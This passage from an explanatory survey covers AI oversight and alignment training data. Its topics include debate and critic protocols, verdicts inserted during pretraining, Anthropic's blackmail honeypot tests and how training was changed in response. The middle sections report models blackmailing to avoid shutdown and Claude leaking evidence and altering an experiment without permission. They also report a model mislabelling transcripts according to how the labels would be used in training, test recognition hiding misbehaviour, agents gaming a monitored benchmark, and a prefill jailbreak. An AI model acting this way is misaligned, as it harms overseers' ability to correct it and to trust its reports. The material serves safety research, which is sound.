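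| Order of rounds | MMLU (%) | MATH (%) | Chess moves (%) | Average tokens on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, debate, debate | 68.1 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 4,364 |
| Debate, debate, reflection | 65.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 3,510 |
| Debate, reflection, debate | 55.8 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 3,295 |
| Debate, reflection, reflection | 59.1 | 37.6 | 51.1 | 2,665 |
| Reflection, debate, debate | 41.3 | 39.8 | 49.6 | 3,476 |
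| Reflection, debate, reflection | 48.2 | 42.2 | 49.0 | 2,651 |
| Reflection, reflection, debate | 55.7 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 2,691 |
| Reflection, reflection, reflection | 54.0 | 38.0 | 52.4 | 1,976 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that groups generally do better when they start with debate. The evidence is clearest on MMLU, where two rounds of debate followed by reflection gave 65.0%, while the same rounds with reflection first gave 41.3%. Agents that reconsider alone may change right answers to wrong ones before the others have seen them, which would fit Huang's results. On chess moves, the order hardly mattered, and three rounds of reflection did slightly better than three rounds of debate while using fewer tokens. The MMLU and MATH tests had only 50 questions each, so each question is worth two percentage points.

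Debate of this kind aims at agreement, and no judge decides who was right. Huang and colleagues found it a poor use of computation. On school mathematics, agents that exchanged nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Neither study trained a model on the results, so both measured the quality of the answers and not what a policy would learn from them.

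### Reflection in pretraining

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, use reflection without revision. They cut pretraining text into pieces of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one. They inserted the verdict after each piece, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and ended the text after an unsafe verdict. A model trained on such text should learn to judge its own writing as it goes and to stop when it becomes harmful. They also inserted verdicts into the fine-tuning answers.

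In one of the attacks tested, someone supplies the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. A model with 1.7 billion parameters and no inserted verdicts complied in 64.2% of cases. Inserting verdicts only in pretraining didn't help (65.5%). Inserting them only in fine-tuning reduced the figure to 17.7%, and using them in both stages reduced it to 7.5%. Most of the protection came from fine-tuning, but pretraining added to it.

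The model also recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses when verdicts appeared in both stages, compared with 80.4% when they appeared only in fine-tuning, but slightly more of its warnings were false. Its general ability was almost the same as that of a model trained without verdicts.

The protection depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The team normally mixed about 30 of its own examples into any later fine-tuning data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict. When they removed both measures, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the harmful compliance rate from 7.0% to 79.5%. Even when the method works, it only blocks bad answers and does not produce better ones.

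### Critics that help others

A critic can also help a human judge. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tested this on summaries. People who saw a model's critiques found more faults, both minor and serious, in about the same time, and gave the summaries lower ratings. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The critiques may have been good, but people may also have accepted some without checking them carefully.

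*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the paper on OpenAI's CriticGPT, tested critics of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Longer critiques were more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints. An invented bug can lead a judge to reject a correct program or lead the program's author to change code that works.

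Critics can provide training data for agents too. In *Opera* (2026), a critic sends notes to an agent during long coding tasks. When the critic was a stronger model, fine-tuning the agent on its own attempts with these notes worked as well on unfamiliar code as training it to imitate the stronger model, and it preserved the agent's general abilities better. With the notes, stronger agents solved more of the tasks they had been failing, but they also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved. The notes rarely made weaker agents worse, but helped them less often.

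### A weak critic for a strong model

Overseeing advanced systems usually requires a weaker model to criticise a stronger one. In on-policy critique distillation (OPCD), a method from 2026, the weak critic only has to suggest a direction for revision that isn't misleading. It doesn't have to solve the task or choose between answers. For the shop's coding log, it might write, "Check whether the agent switched off any tests."

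The strong model writes eight answers to each question. The weak model criticises each answer, and the strong model revises it. The method keeps a critique only if the revised answer passes an outcome check and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance.

The strong model does not then imitate its revised answers. It goes back through its original answer twice, with and without the critique in the prompt, and each time gives probabilities for every next word. Training moves the probabilities without the critique towards those with it. For an answer $y$ to question $x$ with critique $f$, the loss is

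$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer before word $t$ and $\pi$ gives the strong model's probabilities. KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the answer so far is "Every test that ran passed". Without the critique, the model gives "so" a probability of 0.8 and "but" 0.2. With it, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. The loss at this word is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.6)$, or about 0.33, and it reaches zero when the model gives "but" a probability of 0.6 without any reminder. After each pass through the questions, the updated model writes new answers and the weak model criticises those, so the critiques keep up with the policy's current mistakes.

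The developers tested OPCD on instruction following, using the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 with a smaller related model as its critic. Average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic improved from 38.2% to 42.7%.

The result on instructions is more convincing because accuracy was still 68.7% at the end of training. The science figure is the best of ten passes through the data, and developers can identify that pass only if they have the correct answers. After the last pass, accuracy was only 39.3%. The filter's outcome check also needs a known answer or a reliable rule. OPCD has therefore shown that a weak model's hints can be useful when something else confirms the result, but it has not yet shown this for work that nobody can check.

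### Measuring whether revision helps

On tasks with an answer key, developers should count repaired and spoiled answers separately, because the net change can hide many of both. In experiments by Stav and colleagues, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions from 11.0% to 13.5%. But it also spoiled the model's answers to 8.5% of the questions, or 77% of those it had initially answered correctly. The model gained overall only because it also corrected many wrong answers, a pattern that looks more like choosing again than finding errors.

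Developers don't need an answer key to measure how often and how much a model revises. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, found that their fine-tuned models often changed nothing between attempts. They measured this by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other.

Revisions that are longer but no better are harder to detect, since a judge may prefer them for their length. Developers can add harmless padding to the original answer and see whether the judge prefers the padded version to the original. They can also check how often revisions win when they are no longer than the originals. Scoring more than one quality helps too. In Constitutional AI, reward models trained on human preferences rated each round of revision as more harmless than the last, but less helpful.

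Developers can test whether a critique affects the revision by replacing it with one written for a different answer. If the revisions are just as good, the specific content of the critiques isn't improving them. Developers can also check whether the model changed the passage that was criticized.

A critique can influence the revision and still be wrong, so its accuracy needs a separate test. Recchia and colleagues compare the error that a critic names with an expert's description of the error. In the shop's log, a critic might object to step 1,900, which is fine, and prompt the policy to look again and notice the disabled test at step 2,311. The revised report would be correct and suitable for training the policy, but training a critic on the critique would teach it to flag step 1,900.

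## A worked example with ethical dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI agents at fictional companies could protect themselves or their goals by doing something unethical. In one test, an agent with access to company email learns that its operators plan to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. It can then threaten to expose him. Researchers call this kind of constructed temptation a honeypot scenario. Models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes chose blackmail.

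*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training data in response. Anyone can recognise blackmail, so judging the model's behaviour was fairly easy. The hard part was generating data that would also improve behaviour in situations unlike those in the data.

### A gap in the safety data

The team considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of chats without tools, while the test gave the model control of an email account. They suspect that in this unfamiliar position the model relied on what it had learned from internet text, treated the prompt as the opening of a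 drama, and acted like the AIs in science fiction.

This fits well with the finding that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The team also notes that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, which would be odd if training had caused it. But that run used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training in coding or other skills caused the misbehaviour.

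### Training close to the test

The team first tried training on scenarios similar to those in its tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a rival AI. A model then discarded the responses in which the assistant acted unethically. The team fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words). The fine-tuned model's average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with Anthropic's usual reward model worked even less well, probably because that model evaluated such situations poorly.

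In all of these responses the assistant did the right thing, but in many it gave little reason for it. In one, the assistant was told that staff wanted it to sabotage a competitor's diagnostic system. It worked through the business situation and then refused in a sentence or two. The team therefore generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation, and removed those instructions before training. In the best version, they told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The assistant then discussed the ethics of the situation at greater length. Training on the new responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

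The improvement from honeypot training did not carry over to Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other kinds of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models trained on this data, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Training on scenarios so similar to a test can make the test unreliable, because a low rate of misbehaviour may mean only that the model has learned how to behave in that kind of story.

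### Giving the dilemma to the user

In the team's second dataset, "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, attacks on a power grid now move faster than its staff can respond, so a security architect asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only low-impact steps that are easy to reverse.

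Claude generated the data in six steps.

1. Break Anthropic's constitution into smaller sections.
2. For each section, invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Draft the user's message and any system prompt.
4. Review the draft and rewrite it, removing habits that real users rarely have, such as introducing themselves by name.
5. Answer under added instructions to follow the constitution.
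6. Review the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well on the honeypot tests as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots. The resulting model also had the best overall score of the experimental models on an older version of the broader assessment.

The team then repeated the experiment without some of the steps. Without the rewritten prompts, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error of the full result. Without the rewritten answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that the advice data reduced misbehaviour to zero, but later they credit the rewriting of answers with a 19-fold reduction, which implies a rate of about 1% for the full method.

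Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this data, although it had misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The team preferred it to the more capable Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to this kind of misconduct. Sonnet 4 could probably improve on its own behaviour because it rewrote each answer with the constitution in its context.

### How much data the advice saved

The advice data was about 28 times smaller than the honeypot data that matched it. This is some of the best evidence for the 2024 suggestion that developers could provide more targeted oversight with less synthetic data. But the advice data targeted the principles that the tested behaviour violated rather than the behaviour itself, which may be why it also helped elsewhere.

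The ratio also overstates the effect of the choice of scenario, because Claude wrote the honeypot responses using only added instructions but put the advice through a further rewrite. Without that rewrite, the advice data did worse than even the plain honeypot data, at 19% against 15%. Kutasov and colleagues don't report results for honeypot responses rewritten in the same way, so part of the 28-fold saving may come from better answers rather than better scenarios.

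The number of training tokens also leaves out the work of producing them. Each short conversation required several drafts and reviews, and the team tried many variants of its datasets before settling on one. A smaller dataset is still useful because it takes less time to inspect and is less likely to crowd out other training.

### Teaching with documents and stories

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on generated text that resembles ordinary internet documents rather than conversations. The team applies it to a base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They then briefly fine-tune the model on general chats to teach it to hold a conversation.

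To get enough variety, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It divided these into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI, and wrote several documents for each. Another copy of Claude rewrote every document, and a final check removed those that conflicted with the constitution. The instructions allowed documents to criticise the constitution but not to invent facts about it. The instructions also banned names that models overuse, including Chen and Sarah.

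The team added about 12,000 fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A story can describe why a character makes a decision as well as what the character does. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none targeted blackmail. Adding them to the other documents lowered misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%, though a model that blackmails at that rate still needs further training.

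Models that recalled more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they probably hadn't just memorised the text. However, they answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Unused tools and later training

The team also changed the chats used for safety training with reinforcement learning. It kept the users' requests the same, but added descriptions of tools that were never needed and made the system prompts more varied and complex. Honeypot scores then improved faster. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in the detailed results. The gain may not come from the tools alone, since the system prompts changed too. Even so, the changes widen coverage with little extra work, and the result fits the idea that Claude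 4 had learned to behave well only in simple chats.

The team tested whether the benefits last by giving four versions of a small Claude model, three of them prepared with SDF, the same reinforcement learning. The versions trained on documents and good answers kept their advantage throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models harmless. A harder test would use long training in mathematics and coding, which does not reward good character.

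### What other teams found

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) explains why documents might help. The researchers first trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed those cheese preferences. Because the chats fit both explanations, the documents determined which lesson each copy learned. The first went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

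The same team first trained models on documents about a model specification, a statement of how a model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. On tests like Anthropic's, misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% for another. When the team skipped the documents and fine-tuned on conversations with written reasoning, the rates were 48% and 14%. Training on the documents also let the team match ordinary fine-tuning with 10 to 60 times fewer examples, although one model did about as well without the documents when it had enough examples that included reasoning.

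These results are not independent confirmation. Li and Wichers worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Kutasov was one of their advisers. Their specification also discussed self-preservation, the weakness being tested, at length. In the comments on *Model Spec Midtraining*, a team member explains that for these tests they trained models that were already assistants, although the method normally requires base models.

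The team's comparison of specifications is still informative. A model trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions. The older Qwen model did this in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of about the same total length reduced it to 12%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, an older reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. The third copy received neither set. They then gave all three reasoning training in mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

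The copies ranked as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On most chat tests, the copy trained on good examples scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples, and both did at least as well as the third. All three had similar average scores on tests of agents. The researchers suggest that any document about misbehaviour may make the issue more prominent to the model, whatever the AI in the document does.

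OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, roughly as many as Anthropic's largest document sets, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI's documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) and described AIs in general, while Anthropic's described Claude and the reasons for its principles. OpenAI also left out the fine-tuning on good behaviour that Li and colleagues found essential. In their tests, neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the result of combining them. OpenAI had more success with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour outside the training domains.

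Timing may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short moral reflections into ordinary documents. Models made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the reflections appeared from the start of pretraining. Adding them only near the end improved resistance to jailbreaks but not these choices. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in the smaller model to 19 in the larger one, although the larger model had only three billion parameters.

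Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts Anthropic's procedure to Gemini 3 Flash and is the most useful outside check on it. Training on single-turn advice improved behaviour on all the safety tests, including multi-turn tests and tests with tools. Training on documents helped on most tests but was much harder to use, and the team spent weeks on versions that didn't work or damaged the model's abilities. The researchers recommend saving the best model for critique and rewriting, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that rewriting the answers mattered most.

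They also found a danger in narrow datasets. To teach the model not to guess what users want, they generated examples in which it asked for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the set as a whole taught the model to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary chat data helped, as did searching the whole dataset for repeated patterns.

### Failures the honeypots did not reveal

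Anthropic designed the data, trained the models and ran the main tests, so its low scores need checking against other situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in models from six companies, running each finished scenario 20 times per model. They had adjusted the scenarios to provoke particular models, so the rates show that a failure recurs but not which company's models are safest.

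Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypot tests. In one of the new scenarios, it found its company misreporting a safety result, and the leaders told it to drop the matter. It then gave evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word an innocent-looking question for researchers at other companies. In another scenario, it stopped or changed an experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the same experiment in 11 runs.

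In these cases, Claude acted on ethical concerns instead of trying to preserve itself. There is no evidence that the new training data caused this, but a blackmail test would not reveal such an effect. A model that can explain its principles may also use them to justify overriding the people who supervise it.

The most serious finding for synthetic data is that a model's labels, when it acts as a judge, can depend on how they will be used in training. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant". Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to train future models not to refuse, and in 3.3% when told that "compliant" labels would be used this way instead. Some other companies'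 models showed almost none of this behaviour, but the transcripts involved causes that Claude models tend to defend, so this doesn't show that the other models are honest judges in general.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors considerably. Letting judges decline to answer also helped, but under the looser definition Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases. Developers who use a model to label training data should therefore avoid telling it what the labels are for, although it may still guess their purpose.

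Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models that Anthropic had trained on honeypots, and at least part of its original perfect score on blackmail also seems to have depended on recognising the test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of that recognition, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Letting agents design the data

Anthropic's team improved its datasets by generating a version, training on it, testing the result and trying again. AI agents can now do much of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces specified safety failures with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), where groups of Claude agents invented both the training methods and the data.

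The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and flattery, in small open models. They could see their scores on several tests but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. Their leading methods improved results on a separate hidden test for all ten failures. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over. Larger training sets did not raise scores. With the leading methods, the models followed precise instructions less well in all ten cases, although each drop was within the margin of error.

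In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 generated data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. Training on the best one, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, while the released model closed 72%. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment training.

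That figure overstates what 2,400 examples can do. The early model had already received some safety training, and Sonnet 5 chose its dataset using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Anthropic's usual training also has to prevent problems that this audit does not cover. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment does suggest that once a failure is measurable, an agent can take only days to find a small dataset that reduces it.

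A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts on the ten failures. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in 10 it copied the format of a test into its training data. None of these attempts became a reported result, and the agents made little effort to hide the cheating.

All of this depends on a test that distinguishes a better model from a worse one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that much alignment research has no such test, and that agents doing that research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even without trying to deceive anyone.

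## Using debate to label answers

A judge who has to spot a convincing but wrong safety assessment may know less than the model that wrote it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate for this problem in 2018. Two models argue over an answer, and the judge decides which is right. Developers can train the debaters to win, as Kenton and colleagues did. It is simpler to leave all the models unchanged and keep only the judge's verdict as a label for the answer.

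### Debate and consultancy

| Protocol | Who argues for what | Who sees what | Who speaks when | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with assigned sides | Two models defend opposite answers chosen by the developers | Debaters see the question, both answers, any source text and all earlier speeches. The judge sees the same, except that some experiments hide the source text | Usually both at once in each round | One of the two answers |
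| Proposer-critic debate | The proposer defends its own answer, and the critic agrees or disagrees | Everyone sees the task, the answer and all earlier speeches | The proposer answers, the critic takes a position, then both speak at once in each round | "Correct" or "incorrect" |
| Consultancy with an assigned answer | One model defends an answer chosen by the developers, which is wrong half the time | As in debate with assigned sides | The model and the judge take turns, and the judge can ask questions | One of the two answers |
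| Open consultancy | One model defends its own answer | Everyone sees the task, the answer and all earlier speeches | The model answers, then argues. Some versions let the judge ask questions | "Correct" or "incorrect" |

If two models are assigned sides on the coding agent's report that the shop's payment system is ready for release, one has to argue that it is ready and the other that it isn't, regardless of what each would have concluded on its own. In a proposer-critic debate, the critic can agree that the report is right. In consultancy, no second model looks for the disabled test, so the judge has to think of asking about it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

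A judge's choice between two answers gives a preference pair, while a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the two suit different kinds of training.

The kind of consultancy that debate is compared with also affects how good debate looks. If developers assign the consultant's answer, a judge who always agrees with the consultant is right 50% of the time. If the consultant argues for its own answer and is right 74% of the time, so is the judge. Debate therefore has a much lower baseline to beat when developers assign the answers.

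Assigning sides also requires a model that can argue well for a false answer. In a New York University project, people who couldn't program judged what a piece of code would output, and the models argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the team dropped the design mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

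### Supplying evidence or checking it

The first clear successes came from experiments that hid the evidence from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, where many of their errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

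Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the text from the judge. Human judges made fewer errors with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, even for judges whose preferences were not used in the optimisation.

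Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy on every task when the developers assigned the answers to be argued. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped on the hidden-text questions, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

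This suggests that much of the early benefit came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge check an argument. Khan's results suggest the same, since debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the text.

The distinction matters less for long work, such as the 4,000-step log, because a debater who quotes the right step is in effect supplying evidence. The mixed results are more discouraging for short work with a subtle error, where the judge has read every line and still can't tell whether the work is correct.

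### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case in May 2026. Their judges saw the whole task and the proposed answer, and they compared debate with open consultancy. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged.

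The table gives the change in macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on right and wrong answers equally. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict, based on a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge (%) | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy / debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
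| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 / 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 / 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 / 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 / 53 |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two. The first Qwen pairing gained only 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, because consultancy then worked better. A fair range for the gain in the three pairings is therefore about 7 to 16 points.

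On those three pairings, the judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than under consultancy. Accepting a wrong answer is the error that does the most damage in training. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes the program fail or a grid that doesn't fit the proposed rule.

Macro-F1 can rise even if a judge gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it tends to be higher when verdicts are balanced. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, while one who accepts half at random scores 0.50. But a judge who had only become more sceptical would also have rejected more right answers, and in this experiment the share of right answers rejected stayed roughly flat. Most of the improvement therefore looks genuine.

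Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate produced no gain. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. Their judges also did less checking after reading a critique, and often just summarised it.

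A critic can be good at checking answers without meeting the first condition, because its lead over the judge is what mattered. All five debater models were better at verifying answers (76% to 91% accuracy) than at producing them (60% to 74% solved).

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On the three successful pairings, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges saw the full debate or only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement. Adding a second independent consultant to argue the proposer's side also failed to close the gap on the code tasks. For labelling, one answer, one critique and one verdict seem to be enough, and they take much less work than a full debate.

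In the successful cases, the judges ended up within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, which would also happen if they had simply copied it. The checking rates are evidence against plain copying, but the review calculated them only for correct verdicts, so we don't know how often these judges checked a critique that misled them. If a judge adds so little, developers could use the critic's verdict directly, unless they distrust the critic. In that case they need to know that the judge would catch it lying, and an experiment in which the critic is free to give its own verdict can't establish that.

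Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are only enough to support a hypothesis. The two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so the data can't show whether one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability may explain part of the result. In every pairing, the critic and judge were models from the same developer, so they may share blind spots.

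### Human and AI judges

Michael's judges started with no strong opinion on the question. In practice, judges often have one, and a debater could exploit it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a mistaken belief.

The study had 507 participants across five conditions. Each participant saw one of ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants in each condition began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants then chose between two specific claims, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned claims in three turns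 of up to 100 words, and the participants chose again.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points lower and would have risen to about 50% by guessing again. With roughly a hundred people per condition, the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, a range that includes 50%.

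These verdicts would make poor labels. Filtering them by confidence helped, but not enough. When the team kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, about a quarter remained, and a quarter of those were wrong.

The AI judges in the next table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
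| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2, Gemma and the human participants were statistically significant. The paper's title accurately describes who gained from debate, but it could mislead a developer choosing a judge. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy and raised people's, but Claude was still far more accurate afterwards. Most of the models probably knew the facts from training, so debate could add little. Gemma's sharp drop in accuracy is more worrying, because overseeing advanced systems would involve judges much weaker than the debaters.

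The team also told models to hold a true or a false belief. In this setup, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt asked the models to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following instructions.

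Using several judges improved accuracy more when the judges were people than when they were models. A vote weighted by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best human result in the study. Letting them discuss the debate afterwards brought no improvement. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was the only one right gave up its answer in discussion 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was the only one wrong. In panels of different models, the judge who was the only one wrong gave up its answer more often. Developers who can run several judges should probably use different models and collect their verdicts separately, though the study didn't test that exact combination.

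Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, found that human evaluators could become more confident in wrong answers after doing research. They also reanalysed an earlier success for a simple oversight method, which suggests a demanding baseline in which judges answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. A protocol needs to beat this baseline to justify the extra effort.

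### Letting the experts change their minds

Debaters who can't concede have to keep defending an answer after they see that it is wrong. Other researchers have begun to question the debate format. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) investigate the limits of free-form debate, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, have the debaters try to agree instead of competing.

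In Jiang's protocol, two strong models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why. They stop when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one model in a pair had answered correctly. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both small and old. In double consultancy, the judge reads a separate case from each model, and the models do not respond to each other.

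| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
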